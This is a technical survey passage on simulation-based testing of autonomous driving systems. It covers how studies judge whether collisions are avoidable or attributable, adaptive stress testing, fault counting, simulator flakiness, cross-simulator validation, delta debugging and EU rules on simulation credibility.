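The combined search in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020) looks for a scenario and a set of alternative planner weights together. It maximises the difference in danger between the original planner and the altered one, while keeping the change in weights small. The new weights may prevent only one crash, so a later version looks for weights that prevent several.

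Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that collisions can also come from faulty planning logic, perception or control. If no choice of weights can make up for such a fault, the crash counts as unavoidable under this definition, and the tester may discard it.

### Was there room or time?

A kinematic check is cheaper because it needs only the recording. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use one to judge collisions from a generator made of two language models. A small model writes the scenarios, and a stronger one gives it advice when progress stalls. Their check looks at sampled moments in the last two seconds before impact. The collision is avoidable if, at any of those moments,

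- the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or
- the free road ahead was longer than v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres, with a = 6.5 m/s².

CARLA's built-in driver was tested on a multi-lane map with two other cars, at two target speeds. The table shows the share of collisions that counted as avoidable, averaged over ten runs.

| Generator | 60 mph | 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene, a language-model generator | 23.6% | 78.7% |
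| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |

The figure for Teach-to-Crash was 84.1 percent with TransFuser driving at the higher speed setting. Ghazal and colleagues call the check a heuristic, say they chose its parameters themselves, and treat its results as weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable fault.

Teach-to-Crash's lead is also weak evidence for the generator. It prompts its models to produce avoidable collisions and shows them which earlier collisions were labelled avoidable. At 60 mph, its rate varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 18 percentage points) that its lead over PAFOT could be due to chance. The rates also depend heavily on the car's speed. ChatScene's more than tripled when the car drove a fifth slower, which cuts the required free road from 57 metres to 37.

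The words "at any of those moments" cause another problem. When another vehicle rams the car from behind, the road ahead is usually clear, so this definition counts the crash as avoidable. (The program has a setting that can exclude rear collisions.) The definition also counts a crash as avoidable when another vehicle cuts in front half a second before impact, because the road was still clear a second earlier.

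Tran and colleagues instead compare the software with a careful human driver, using a model from Japan's car manufacturers' association. After noticing a danger, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and 0.75 seconds to apply the brake. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. They count a collision as avoidable if this driver would have prevented it by braking alone.

At 14 metres per second, the careful driver needs about 33 metres to stop, of which braking takes 12.3. If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the software with a half-second reaction can stop easily, but a crash would still count as unavoidable because the model driver could not have stopped. Under this human standard, such a crash therefore does not count against software that reacts no faster than a person. The model also ignores steering, which might prevent some crashes that braking cannot.

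When a collision is avoidable, it is hard to blame on the scenario. Tran and colleagues chose scenarios in which a collision was only just avoidable, with an oncoming car making a U-turn or swerving around an obstacle. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and six learned drivers, and 176 of 426 runs ended in a collision. At least one system avoided a collision in every scenario. Autoware's U-turn collisions disappeared when they added an emergency brake that acts if the time to collision falls below two seconds.

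A collision is also weak evidence of a software fault if the car's sensors had little chance to detect the other vehicle. In *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024) count a collision as avoidable only if the other vehicle was within range of both the camera and the laser scanner for at least 90 percent of the last 60 frames (3 seconds). They excluded 141 of 3,730 runs. This rule removes most collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, but it can also remove those in which the car drove too fast towards a blind corner.

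Studies define useful collisions in so many ways that the shares they report are hardly comparable. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety* reports that an ideal vehicle acting two seconds before impact could have avoided more than 90 percent of the accidents it generated, even though the other road users were trying to get close.

### Who broke the rules?

A driver may be able to avoid a crash that someone else caused, so responsibility is a separate matter. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes searches that reward breaches of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues proposed in 2017. For a car following another, the rules require a gap of at least

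d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B).

Here v is the follower's speed and w is the leader's. During a response time ρ, the follower may accelerate at a rate a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than B. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 40 metres.

Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and brakes. That car broke the safe gap, so it is responsible, provided the ego vehicle responds as the rules require. If the ego vehicle itself closes the gap from 50 metres to 15, it is at fault. But the verdict depends on the chosen constants. Raising b from 4 to 6, for example, shortens the safe gap to 22 metres.

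Huai and colleagues avoid writing such rules by having copies of Apollo control every vehicle in their tool, DoppelTest. If two copies collide, at least one must have made a mistake. Pedestrians still follow fixed paths, and in 42 of the 165 scenarios with violations, a pedestrian walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The other 123 revealed faults in Apollo.

This design can produce complicated failures. In one scenario, a car crossed the centre line to pass a stopped vehicle, then stopped to yield to an oncoming car. The oncoming car tried to go round it and also got stuck. The first car then moved back into its lane and hit the vehicle it had been passing, which had since started moving. But other drivers don't behave like Apollo, so the tests may miss situations that only a reckless or hesitant human would create.

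### Preferring likely failures

Adaptive stress testing changes the search itself. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that a tester can almost always force a failure, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure. A program controls the disturbances x, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, and a probability model gives the likelihood p(x | s) of each disturbance in the current situation s. The program's reward is

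- log p(x | s) at each step before the end,
- R_E if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance.

The search maximises total reward. Adding the logarithms of the steps' probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total favours failures made of ordinary events. In these three invented runs of ten steps each, an ordinary step has probability 0.5.

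| Run | Sum of log p | Total, R_E = 0 | Total, R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses normally and the car hits them | −6.9 | −6.9 | 93.1 |
| Pedestrian leaps out (probability 0.0001) and the car hits them | −15.4 | −15.4 | 84.6 |
| Pedestrian crosses normally and the car misses by 5 m | −6.9 | −11.9 | −11.9 |

With no bonus for failure, the search ranks a miss above the second crash. The bonus must be large enough to rank any failure above any safe run.

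In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 metres per second. The search controls both the pedestrian and the errors in the car's sensors. They warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can return a failure that is not the most likely one.

An early use of search-based testing was on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes before it became an international standard in 2018. Their search had no access to the software's internal state, so it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier moment. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a model based on radar data.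 In 18 of them, the search brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The starting positions were already risky, so 18 percent is not an estimate of how often this happens in service.

In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb was now below the other. In others, a pilot first flew opposite to the instruction, which real pilots seldom do. The model allowed this because it generated a pilot's movements during the delay as if no instruction had arrived. Errors in the probability model can mislead a search for likely failures.

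Likely failures aren't always the software's fault either. A distracted driver hitting a stationary car from behind is an ordinary crash. Lee and colleagues' differential version runs a new system and an older one side by side and rewards failures that happen only to the new one. If the older system avoids the failure, that is some evidence that the danger was manageable, though the two simulations can receive different disturbances once the systems behave differently.

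### How many faults are behind a hundred failures?

Even after unavoidable crashes are excluded, many of the remaining crashes may come from the same fault. Methods for counting distinct failures vary widely between papers.

| Tool | Failures | Groups | How the groups were made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 59 | 5 | type of violation |
| SafePlanner | 520 | 15 | root cause |
| DoppelTest | 123 | 8 | behaviour, sorted by hand |
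| Teach-to-Crash, average run at 60 mph | 409 | 405 | automatic comparison of scenarios |

Teach-to-Crash divides each scenario into six segments of 10 seconds. It counts two failures as distinct if, in any segment, either of the other cars has a different target position or a speed in a different 10 mph band. But a run ends at the collision, which came after 17 seconds on average, so a typical run never reaches the last four segments. Two failures can therefore count as distinct even if they differ only in segments that neither run reached.

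DoppelTest's groups of failures are more useful to an engineer. The largest contains 41 crashes in which Apollo reacted too late when another road user changed direction. Another 33 failures were incomplete stops at stop signs. Two groups contain only two failures each. If failures occurred independently, a search half as long would have had a 44 percent chance of missing at least one of them entirely.

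Even these groups are based on behaviour rather than faults in the code. Several different faults might make Apollo react late, and one fault could appear in two groups, as with EMOOD's patterns. The surest way to count faults is to correct them one at a time, rerunning all the failures after each fix to see which disappear. This takes far more work than comparing scenarios, so automatic counts are best used only for comparing tools that apply the same counting rule.

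### Where human judgement differs from the metric

People who watch the recordings sometimes disagree with the scores. Nishiyama and colleagues replayed runs with a very low time to collision and found many in which the ego vehicle was correctly yielding to a car that turned across its path without slowing. In those runs, the low time to collision was a sign of danger but not of a mistake by the planner.

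A traffic rule can be just as hard to apply. In one DoppelTest scenario, Apollo braked for a yellow light and stopped on the stop line. After the light turned red, Apollo completed its left turn because it checks for signals only ahead of the car's front end. Huai and colleagues found that the written law was unclear about exactly where the car could be when the light changed, so they asked a police officer, who confirmed that a driver would get a ticket. They counted the run as a failure and suggested that Apollo take the car's length into account.

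Such checks depend on the opinions of a few people, who often built the tool themselves. ScenicRules tested its rulebook more broadly, and the rulebook agreed with the majority of human judges in about four cases out of five. A score that differs from human judgment in about one case out of five can still guide a search, but someone should watch the failures it finds before reporting them as faults.

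### What an unavoidable crash can still reveal

Discarding every unavoidable crash would also discard some useful ones. A car travelling at 14 metres per second cannot avoid the pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. At 8 metres per second, it would need 4 metres to react and 4 to brake, so it would stop with 2 metres to spare. A careful driver slows down beside parked vans. The software could have prevented the crash by doing the same a few seconds earlier, even though the crash was unavoidable once the pedestrian appeared.

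Apollo may have made a similar mistake in one of the crashes from the random generator. Another car approached a stop sign at 10 metres per second and didn't slow down. Apollo predicted first that the car would stop, then that it would go straight on, and drove into the junction. The other car turned right and hit it. Huai and colleagues blame the other driver entirely, and legally they are probably right, but a cautious driver might have waited on seeing that the car wasn't slowing. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes Waymo's tests of this kind of situation, in which another road user starts the conflict and the Waymo car has to take urgent evasive action.

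Unavoidable crashes also show the limits of safe operation. If a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop for a pedestrian who appears 10 metres ahead, its operator can lower its speed on streets lined with parked vans. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* describes a search for scenarios at this boundary, where a collision is only just avoidable. A tester can approximate this with an ordinary search by saving the unavoidable crashes separately and replaying each at a lower speed, starting five or ten seconds before impact.

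## Noisy simulators and the gap to real vehicles

A collision found by a search may not happen again when the tester reruns the same scenario. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, show a car in CARLA coming up behind a bicycle. The car avoids the bicycle in one run and hits it in another, with the same scenario and driving software. Testers call such a simulation flaky, and each score a search receives from it is only one of several that the same scenario could have produced.

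### Why two runs differ

A driving simulator draws camera images, moves the vehicles and controls the background traffic, often at the same time. These jobs run as separate threads, and the order in which they finish depends on what else the computer is doing. If a camera image reaches the driving software one step late, the car may brake one step late. At 20 steps per second and a speed of 14 metres per second, the car would travel another 0.7 metres before braking.

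Many simulators have a synchronous mode, which makes the simulator wait for the driving software at every step. This removes much of the variation but not all of it. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, discuss several other likely causes:

- Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same forces in a different order can change the last digit of a position. Interactions between vehicles can then magnify the difference.
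- Some programs schedule their work by the real clock instead of simulated time, so a slow computer can give a different result from a fast one.
- CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, whose makers optimised it for games and films. Smooth pictures matter more there than exact repetition.

The driving software can add variation of its own. A planner may use random numbers, or a neural network may take slightly longer to produce a steering command in one run than in the next.

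Osikowicz and colleagues looked for when two runs of the same scenario first differ. They recorded the sensor readings and driving commands in 220 short CARLA scenarios, using a neural-network driver called TransFuser++. The runs differed in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 the first difference came within the first three steps, or 0.15 seconds, so most of the variation began with how the simulator set up the scene.

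By their measure, the similarity between two runs fell below 10 percent after 12 seconds. The measure magnifies small differences because it multiplies together the similarities of all readings and commands so far. After 12 seconds there are about 480, so the product falls to about 10 percent even when the average similarity is 99.5 percent. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios differed at all.

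### How often the verdict changes

Amini and colleagues generated random scenarios for five combinations of simulator and driver and ran each scenario ten times. They fixed the random seeds where they could and used synchronous mode. The table shows the share of scenarios that passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others.

| Simulator and driver | Scenarios | Lane-keeping | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
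|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 100 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 1,000 | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1,000 | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The 41,000 simulations would take one computer about 78 days at the average times that Amini and colleagues give.

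The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver. The lane-keeping verdict changed in fewer than one in a hundred scenarios on an empty single-lane road, but in two out of three in a town with other vehicles. The contests between road generators use empty roads, so flakiness probably had little effect on their failure counts. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) also tested lane-keeping on empty roads in BeamNG, and discarded the flaky tests.

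Amini and colleagues conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, but each simulator ran its own built-in driver, so the drivers may explain part of the difference. The comparison between Pylot and TransFuser is easier to interpret because both drove in CARLA. TransFuser is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Pylot uses several networks followed by a conventional controller, which may correct small errors before they affect the steering.

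Osikowicz and colleagues found that 96 of their 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6 percent) were flaky over ten runs, compared with 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. Their stricter definition counts a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changes, so one collision in the first run and two in the second is enough, even though the car fails both times. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied a lot. Collisions with pedestrians and red-light violations hardly varied, perhaps partly because they could occur in fewer scenarios.

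In one of the flakiest scenarios, a car cuts in on a motorway. In one run, the car accelerates past the ego vehicle, cuts in and causes a severe crash. In another, it changes lanes while still behind the ego vehicle, the collision is milder, and the ego vehicle finishes its route.

Discarding every flaky scenario would remove useful tests as well as simulator errors. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios in CARLA, with ten runs of each. Only one scenario broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. Others showed problems an engineer would want to know about. In nine, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in the rest, and in five, it sometimes didn't move after the traffic light turned green.

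### Failures that come from luck

Suppose a search tries 200 scenarios that look harmless, and each turns unsafe in one run out of ten. If the search runs each scenario once, it reports about

200 × 0.1 = 20 failures.

When the tester reruns those 20, only about two fail again. If the tests also include five scenarios in which a serious fault makes the car fail nine times in ten, those five add 4.5 failures on average, which is only about 18 percent of all reported failures.

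This selection effect also distorts the scores of runs that pass. Suppose all 200 scenarios have an average clearance of 1.5 metres, and the clearance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The lowest of the 200 single runs will be around 0.1 metres. A genetic algorithm that stores this chance score will keep the scenario as a parent, even though its children score around 1.5 metres. The noise misleads the search as a surrogate's errors do, except that here the misleading score comes from the full simulator. Rerunning each parent once per generation and averaging its scores would gradually correct the mistake.

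A failure that recurs in one run out of ten can come from the driving software or from the simulator. If the car hits a cyclist because the cyclist started a few centimetres further left, the software has a serious fault, since real cyclists vary by much more than that. But if the simulator delivered an image late in a way that the car's own computer never would, the fault is in the test. The failure rate can be the same in both cases, so an engineer has to find out what differed between the runs to tell them apart.

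Rerunning every scenario is also an inefficient way to find more failures. Amini and colleagues compared random testing that runs each scenario once with random testing that runs it ten times and keeps the worst score. With Pylot driving, 1,000 scenarios produced 19 failures of the vehicle-distance requirement when run once each and 66 when run ten times each. They present this as a clear win for reruns, but the reruns took ten times as many simulations. At the single-run rate, 10,000 different scenarios run once would have produced about 190 failures.

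(Their figures for CARLA's built-in driver are harder to use. They report 645 failures of the same requirement with ten runs and none with single runs, although only 66 of that driver's 1,000 scenarios changed verdict in the earlier experiment.)

### Average, worst run or failure rate

A search that runs a scenario more than once has to combine the results into one score. These three invented scenarios have ten runs each, and the numbers are clearance minus the required distance, in metres.

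| Scenario | Ten runs | Average | Worst run | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | nine at 2.0, one at −0.5 | 1.75 | −0.5 | 10% |
| Q | ten at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0% |
| R | four at 0.3, six at −0.1 | 0.06 | −0.1 | 60% |

P is the most dangerous car judged by its worst run, but the safest judged by its average. R fails most of the time, and more often than the others, but its average is positive, so a tester who applies the pass mark to the average would pass it.

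Scoring a scenario by its worst run suits a tester who wants to know whether a failure is possible at all. Surrealist scored its drone scenes this way. However, the worst score can only stay the same or get worse as runs are added. A scenario that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 10 percent chance of showing a failure in ten runs and a 63 percent chance in a hundred, so scenarios are comparable only if they have had the same number of runs.

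The failure rate is the easiest of the three to interpret, but it stays at zero until the first failure, so it cannot guide the search before then. It is also imprecise when there are few runs. If ten runs all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure. A reasonable compromise is to guide the search with the average and report the failure rate of whatever the search finds.

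All three take the same computing time. Running each of 1,000 two-minute scenarios ten times takes 14 days on one computer, compared with 1.4 days for running each once. Running everything once and repeating only the failures takes much less time. In the example with 200 scenarios, ten more runs of each of the 20 failures bring the total to 400 simulations, compared with 2,000 for repeating everything. However, a scenario that fails half the time has an even chance of passing its first run and never being repeated, so it makes sense to also repeat the scenarios that passed by the smallest margins.

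Amini and colleagues use a classifier to determine which scenarios to repeat. After eachScenario's first run, it predicts from the scenario's parameters and scores whether the scores would vary noticeably between runs. The program repeats the scenario only while the prediction is "flaky", up to ten runs. With Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations for 1,000 scenarios, compared with 10,000 for running every scenario ten times. The worst scores it found indicated more danger than those from single runs, but less than those from ten runs per scenario. With BeamNG, it needed 4,396 simulations, slightly more than the 4,153 needed by a simple rule that runs every scenario twice and continues only if the two scores differ enough.

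Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each before starting a long experiment. At five minutes per run, this takes 25 hours. If a scenario produces seven different outcomes in ten runs, they advise at least 14 runs. Thirty scenarios are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rule out a small one, because even if none of them is flaky, up to about 10 percent of all scenarios could be.

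### Searching in two simulators at once

Repeating a run can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time, such as tyres that grip too well, but a second simulator with different physics might. An early comparison, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The safety violations and the car's behaviour differed between the two.

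MultiSim, the search that Sorokin and colleagues built for their lane-keeping tests, runs every road in two simulators and gives it four scores. Two measure how close the car came to leaving its lane, one in each simulator. The third is the difference between those two, which the search minimizes, and the fourth rewards roads unlike earlier ones. The table shows the first three for some invented roads, with the distances written as margins.

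| Road | Margin, simulator 1 | Margin, simulator 2 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 m | −0.2 m | 0.1 m |
| B | −1.0 m | 0.9 m | 1.9 m |
| C | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0 m |

A tester wants road A, because the car fails on it in both simulators. But all three roads are on the Pareto front, because none dominates another. B has the lowest margin in the first simulator, and C, on which the car drives safely, has perfect agreement. The disagreement score therefore can't replace a final check that the car failed in both simulators.

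Sorokin and colleagues tested three neural networks that steer from camera images, using BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which simulates a small electric model car. They called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators. To check, they reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator the search had not used, and a failure counted as valid only if the car failed every time.

| Search | Valid share of checked failures |
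|---|---|
| One simulator | 47% |
| Digital siblings (two separate searches, then a comparison) | 65% |
| MultiSim | 70% |

In the first row, more than half of the failures found in a single simulator did not recur reliably in the other two.

MultiSim's results vary widely between pairs of simulators, which the averages don't show, and a tester can't know beforehand which pair will work. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 percent of the failures of DAVE-2, one of the three networks, were valid. For another network, TCP, only 25 percent were valid with the same pair, compared with 80 percent with BeamNG and Udacity.

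The high share of valid failures also comes partly from the method, since MultiSim reports only failures that have already occurred in two of the three simulators. The number of valid failures per search is a fairer measure, and it gives mixed results. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair, and the pair of BeamNG and Udacity found significantly fewer than either simulator alone. For TCP, two of the three pairs found more than any single simulator. Checking more than 6,000 failures took a little over 25 hours, compared with about 1,395 hours of searching, so a tester can also search in one simulator and remove the invalid failures afterwards with little extra time.

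In another experiment, a classifier predicted which roads would give different results in the two simulators, and the search skipped those roads. The median number of valid failures rose, and the search found the first one sooner.

Requiring simulators to agree is a useful filter, but it can remove real failures. BeamNG models how a vehicle's body deforms and its weight shifts, while the other two treat the car as a rigid object. If a car loses control in a way that only BeamNG can reproduce, the failure counts as invalid even though BeamNG may be right. Three simulators can also share a mistake, such as a road surface that is too even.

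### Digital siblings

The digital siblings in the table come from *Two is Better Than One*. They are two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, used in place of a digital twin, which is a simulator that copies one particular vehicle. A digital twin can take up to five years to build, and companies that have one seldom share it.

A separate search in each simulator fills a map of elites, whose cells group roads by number of turns and sharpest curvature. Each simulator then runs the roads that the other one found. For every cell, the program calculates the share of roads on which the car failed in each simulator and multiplies the two shares. If the car failed on 60 percent of the roads in BeamNG and 50 percent in Udacity, the cell gets

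0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

A cell scores high only if the car often fails in both simulators. The score works well for ranking cells but less well as an estimate of the failure rate. If the car fails half the time in each simulator and the real vehicle would too, the product of the two simulated rates is only 25 percent.

To test the idea, the study used the Donkey simulator as the twin of a real one-sixteenth-scale model car and ran all the roads in it too. The siblings' combined failure rates correlated strongly with the twin's and predicted them better than either sibling did alone. Driving quality in the siblings also predicted the twin's failures, so runs in which the car drove badly but stayed on the road were informative. However, the study predicted failures in another simulator rather than the real car, and it covered only lane-keeping on empty roads.

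### Cutting a failure down to its essentials

Once a tester decides a failure is real, someone still has to find its cause, which is difficult if the scenario contains eight road users and only two of them matter. Delta debugging removes the others automatically. It splits the scenario into parts and runs each part alone, then runs the scenario with each part left out. If a smaller version still fails, it continues from that version; otherwise, it tries smaller parts. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

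Each of these decisions relies on a single run. Suppose the two road users that matter cause a crash in 30 percent of runs. One test of them alone then shows no crash 70 percent of the time, and the program wrongly treats the others as necessary. Ten runs cut the chance of that mistake to 3 percent, but testing 20 smaller versions then takes 200 simulations, or nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

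Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapt the method to flaky systems. Their basic version repeats each run, groups the failures by type and checks statistically whether the smaller input still produces the original type of failure, since a shortened scenario can also fail in a new way. A faster version proceeds on provisional results and runs the full set of repeats only when needed. Another version also looks for moments when the simulated environment is stable and starts the reduced test from there.

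They tested the methods on a lift dispatcher from the company Orona, which uses a genetic algorithm to assign lifts to passengers, and on a small wheeled robot in Gazebo. A test of the dispatcher can cover a whole day with thousands of passengers, of whom only a few may matter. The faster versions of the methods cut debugging time substantially, and the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

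Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing parts that added random variation without contributing to the failure. That fits the CARLA recordings, where two runs of the same scenario diverged more with every second. A crash 50 seconds into a drive might therefore recur more often if the test started at 40 seconds, with the car already moving. Nobody in this study tried this with a car or a drone in traffic. For a car, the test would have to restore its speed, its planned path and the positions of everyone around it.

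### From the simulator to the vehicle

Simulators are hardest to compare with real vehicles, because nobody can repeat hundreds of crashes on a test track. *Two is Better Than One* describes an earlier experiment in which three neural networks drove both the physical model car and its digital twin. The distributions of their steering angles were statistically indistinguishable. This is encouraging, but a distribution shows only how often each angle occurred, not where on the track, so two cars with the same distribution could leave the lane in different places. A model car also reveals little about how a two-tonne car behaves on a wet bend.

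Part of the gap is visual, because a network trained on photographs may make mistakes on computer graphics. The digital-siblings study tried to narrow this gap with CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to turn images of one kind into another. CycleGAN was trained on 5,000 images from each simulator and 5,000 photographs from the model car's track. It then made each simulated image look more like a photograph before the image reached the driving network. This changes only the images, so it doesn't make the simulated tyre grip more realistic.

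Results from one driving program can also fail to carry over to another. Birchler and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which roads would make a car leave its lane, and it did worse when they trained it on one program and tested it on another. A collection of hard roads may therefore become less useful when the driving software changes.

A tester with access to a track can estimate the gap directly by repeating a random sample of simulated failures there, at low speed or with foam obstacles. If 12 of 20 failures recur, the estimated recurrence rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent. The tester should also repeat some scenarios that passed in simulation, because a simulator can miss failures that happen on the real vehicle.

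Regulators ask manufacturers for this kind of comparison before they accept simulation as evidence. Under the section on the credibility of simulation tools in the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers have to document what their tools can and cannot represent, check the code for errors, test how sensitive the results are to the inputs, compare simulated results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. A simulator could match track tests on average and still give a different verdict on every third run, so that estimate has to include the variation between repeated runs.
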